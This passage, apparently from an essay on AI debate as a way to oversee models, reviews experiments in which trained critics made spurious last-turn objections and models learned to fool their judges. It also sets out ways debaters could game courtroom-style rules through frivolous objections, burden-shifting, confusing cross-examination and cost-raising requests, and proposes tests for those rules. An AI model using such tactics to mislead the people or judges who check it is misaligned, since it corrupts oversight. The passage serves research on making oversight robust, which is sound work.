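Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections. In the four-turn version, it would first say that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in emotive language in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

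Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. This is possible because the solver learns from the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers. If a judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but being right still doubles the solver's chance of a reward. Training would stop working only if the judge rejected right and wrong answers equally often, for example by rejecting everything. But a judge that rejects 80% of right answers would still be useless for deciding which answers to rely on.

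Appeals courts generally refuse to consider an argument that a party raises for the first time in its final reply, because the other side can't answer it. A debate protocol could address the critic's last-minute reversal in the same way, by limiting the last turn to points already in dispute.

### Training with no opponent at all

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) shows how inaccurate a judge's verdicts can become without a critic. A small Qwen3 model wrote answers to school mathematics problems and judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on the test problems, up from 72%, but the share of all answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

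Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. This left plenty of room for hacking, because the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With 21% of answers right at the start, the gap could be at most 79 points, and it reached 73.5. When the model could reason, it started at about 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. The 94% figure therefore shows what can happen on questions that a model usually gets wrong, and isn't a typical result.

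A jury of different models did not solve the problem. Zhou used three judges from different model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. They still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average across three training runs. When Zhou used their unanimous approval as the training reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in the training also became easier to fool.

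Changing the order of the judge's work was far more effective. When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem independently before deciding, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2% of them, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. This supports the earlier suggestion that a judge should record its own check before reading the critic's conclusion.

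The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem, and this judge could solve 93% of the problems. On harder programming problems, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to an answer first. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer, so designers would have to apply the rule to a smaller question, such as one disputed step that the judge can work out alone.

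### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Critic | Effect of training on the judge's verdicts | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | None | More false acceptances | Rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, with a critic | Trained, with a word limit | Reliability fairly stable | Rose and stayed near its peak |
| Wells and colleagues | Trained, with the last word | More false rejections | Rose |
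| Zhou | None | More false acceptances | Stayed at about 20% |
| Wang | None | More false acceptances | No clear gain, and a fall with weak judges |

Without a critic, training pushes the judge only towards acceptance. A critic pushes the other way, and the judge stays reliable only if the two pressures roughly balance. The word limit probably helped create that balance at DeepMind. Speaking last doesn't explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment.

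The judges and tasks differed too. The DeepMind judge could solve two-thirds of the problems and reasoned at length before voting. Wells and colleagues used a weaker judge, and false rejections increased more slowly when they switched to a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so it had less mathematics left to learn. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

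### How debaters could game the borrowed rules

Each courtroom rule gives debaters something new to exploit. Badhe (2025), in *LegalSim*, built a simple simulation of litigation to look for such abuses. AI agents played the two parties and could request documents, file motions or offer to settle, while a program enforced the rules. In one pattern, an agent raised its opponent's costs by repeatedly requesting documents, and offered to settle between requests. No single request was large enough to bring a penalty.

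Badhe rewarded the trained agent for burdening its opponent, so such tactics were to be expected, and Badhe did not check the simulation against real cases. But a debater rewarded only for winning could find the same tactic if it helps to use up an opponent's fixed computing budget. Harsher penalties may not help if the tactic stays below the threshold for a penalty. In one test, the average score for abusive tactics was 24.6 when the simulated trial judge seldom imposed sanctions and 25.7 when sanctions were very likely. Badhe suggests making a party pay more as the total burden it imposes grows. In AI debate, software could count every page that a debater requests or hands over and base a penalty on the total, which would also discourage debaters from disclosing excessive material.

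Frivolous objections become attractive when raising one takes less effort than answering it. Bob can write "step 7 ignores negative numbers" in five words, and Alice may need fifty to show that it doesn't. American courts can penalise lawyers for claims with no reasonable basis, and a protocol could deduct points from Bob for objections that fail. Suppose a successful objection earns 1 point and a failed one loses 0.25. Objecting is then worthwhile only if Bob thinks he has more than a 20% chance of being right. This deters bluffs but also honest doubts. In a long argument where each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, Bob would challenge none of them. Courts avoid some of this problem by penalising only claims that were unreasonable to make, not every claim that loses.

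Bob can also shift the burden of proof without objecting to anything. In one DeepMind debate before the weakened judge, he asked the judge to examine a correct calculation carefully, but never said it was wrong. Alice defended it in her rebuttal and the judge accepted her answer, but without a rebuttal the hint might have been enough. One of the prompts for Bob had recommended using this tactic if he could find no mistake. The earlier rule that Bob must name an error would prevent it. Alice can shift the burden too, by claiming that her program never fails and challenging Bob to find an input that breaks it. So the protocol should assign the burden before the debate, based on who gives the answer and not on how either side words its claims.

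Cross-examination rewards debaters for asking questions that make honest opponents slip. The rule suggested earlier condemns a debater if at least two of ten copies disagree with the majority, so it is safe only while honest copies rarely slip. Designers would measure the slip rate on ordinary questions, but Bob would learn during training to ask confusing ones. If he raised the rate from 2% to 15%, the rule would condemn an honest debater 46% of the time. Designers would have to measure the rate again during training, using the questions Bob has learned to ask. They would also have to keep retesting any screener that removes misleading arguments, since debaters may learn to use objections to get good arguments removed.

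### How to test the rules

A test should show what each rule contributes and whether the benefit survives training. It could work as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and hide the answers from the debaters and the judge. Keep some questions, including some of a different kind, out of training.
2. Measure how well the judge does alone, then with one debater's answer, and then with a critic. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking at this stage whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies what it says.
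3. Add one courtroom rule and repeat the measurement with debaters that have not trained under it.
4. Train new debaters under that rule, and a comparison group without it, for the same number of steps. Measure both at regular intervals, including long after the reward has stopped rising.
5. Record the accuracy of the answers and of the verdicts, the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, and the cost in computing and judging time.
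6. Keep the rule if it is still worth its cost after training, and then add the next one.

Step 4 is expensive, so designers may want a cheaper test first. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

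Selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where in preliminary runs a critic that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than no critic. But Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems, and selecting from a fixed set of answers can't produce tricks that the model would learn only through training. Selection is therefore a better test for rejecting bad rules than for approving good ones. It also isn't very cheap, at about $500 per problem with rebuttals.

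Extra rounds of debate use more computation, which might improve answers by itself. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment's experiment also gave the solver more room to reason without a debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but not on proofs.

Small tests can mislead. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained one model to write legal arguments that could survive an opponent's attack, and a similar model without the opponent. The first model seemed to have an advantage of about 29% with 18 cases, but the advantage vanished with 29 cases. In a blind comparison of their arguments, the model trained with an opponent won 28 times and lost 29 times.

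To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false positive, designers need about 1,100 independent verdicts per condition. If they collect eight verdicts on each question and those verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, they need about 4,900 per condition, on 615 questions. Judging the same questions with and without the rule takes fewer questions. If the rule corrects a wrong verdict on 10% of questions and makes a correct verdict wrong on 5%, about 470 questions are enough.

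Each condition needs several training runs, and testing on more questions can't make up for having too few. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the model learned to fool the judge in only three of five runs. Somebody who trained one model with a rule and one without it could easily credit the rule with a difference that was due to luck. Testing many rules creates a similar risk. With seven useless rules and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 30% chance that at least one will seem to make a difference.

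Designers who add rules one at a time can also miss useful combinations. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination alone reduced accuracy, but it slightly improved accuracy when the other side could ask further questions afterwards. Designers should therefore test such pairs together. Once they have a full set of rules, they should also remove each one in turn and retrain the debaters, since a rule that was useful at first may add nothing alongside the others.
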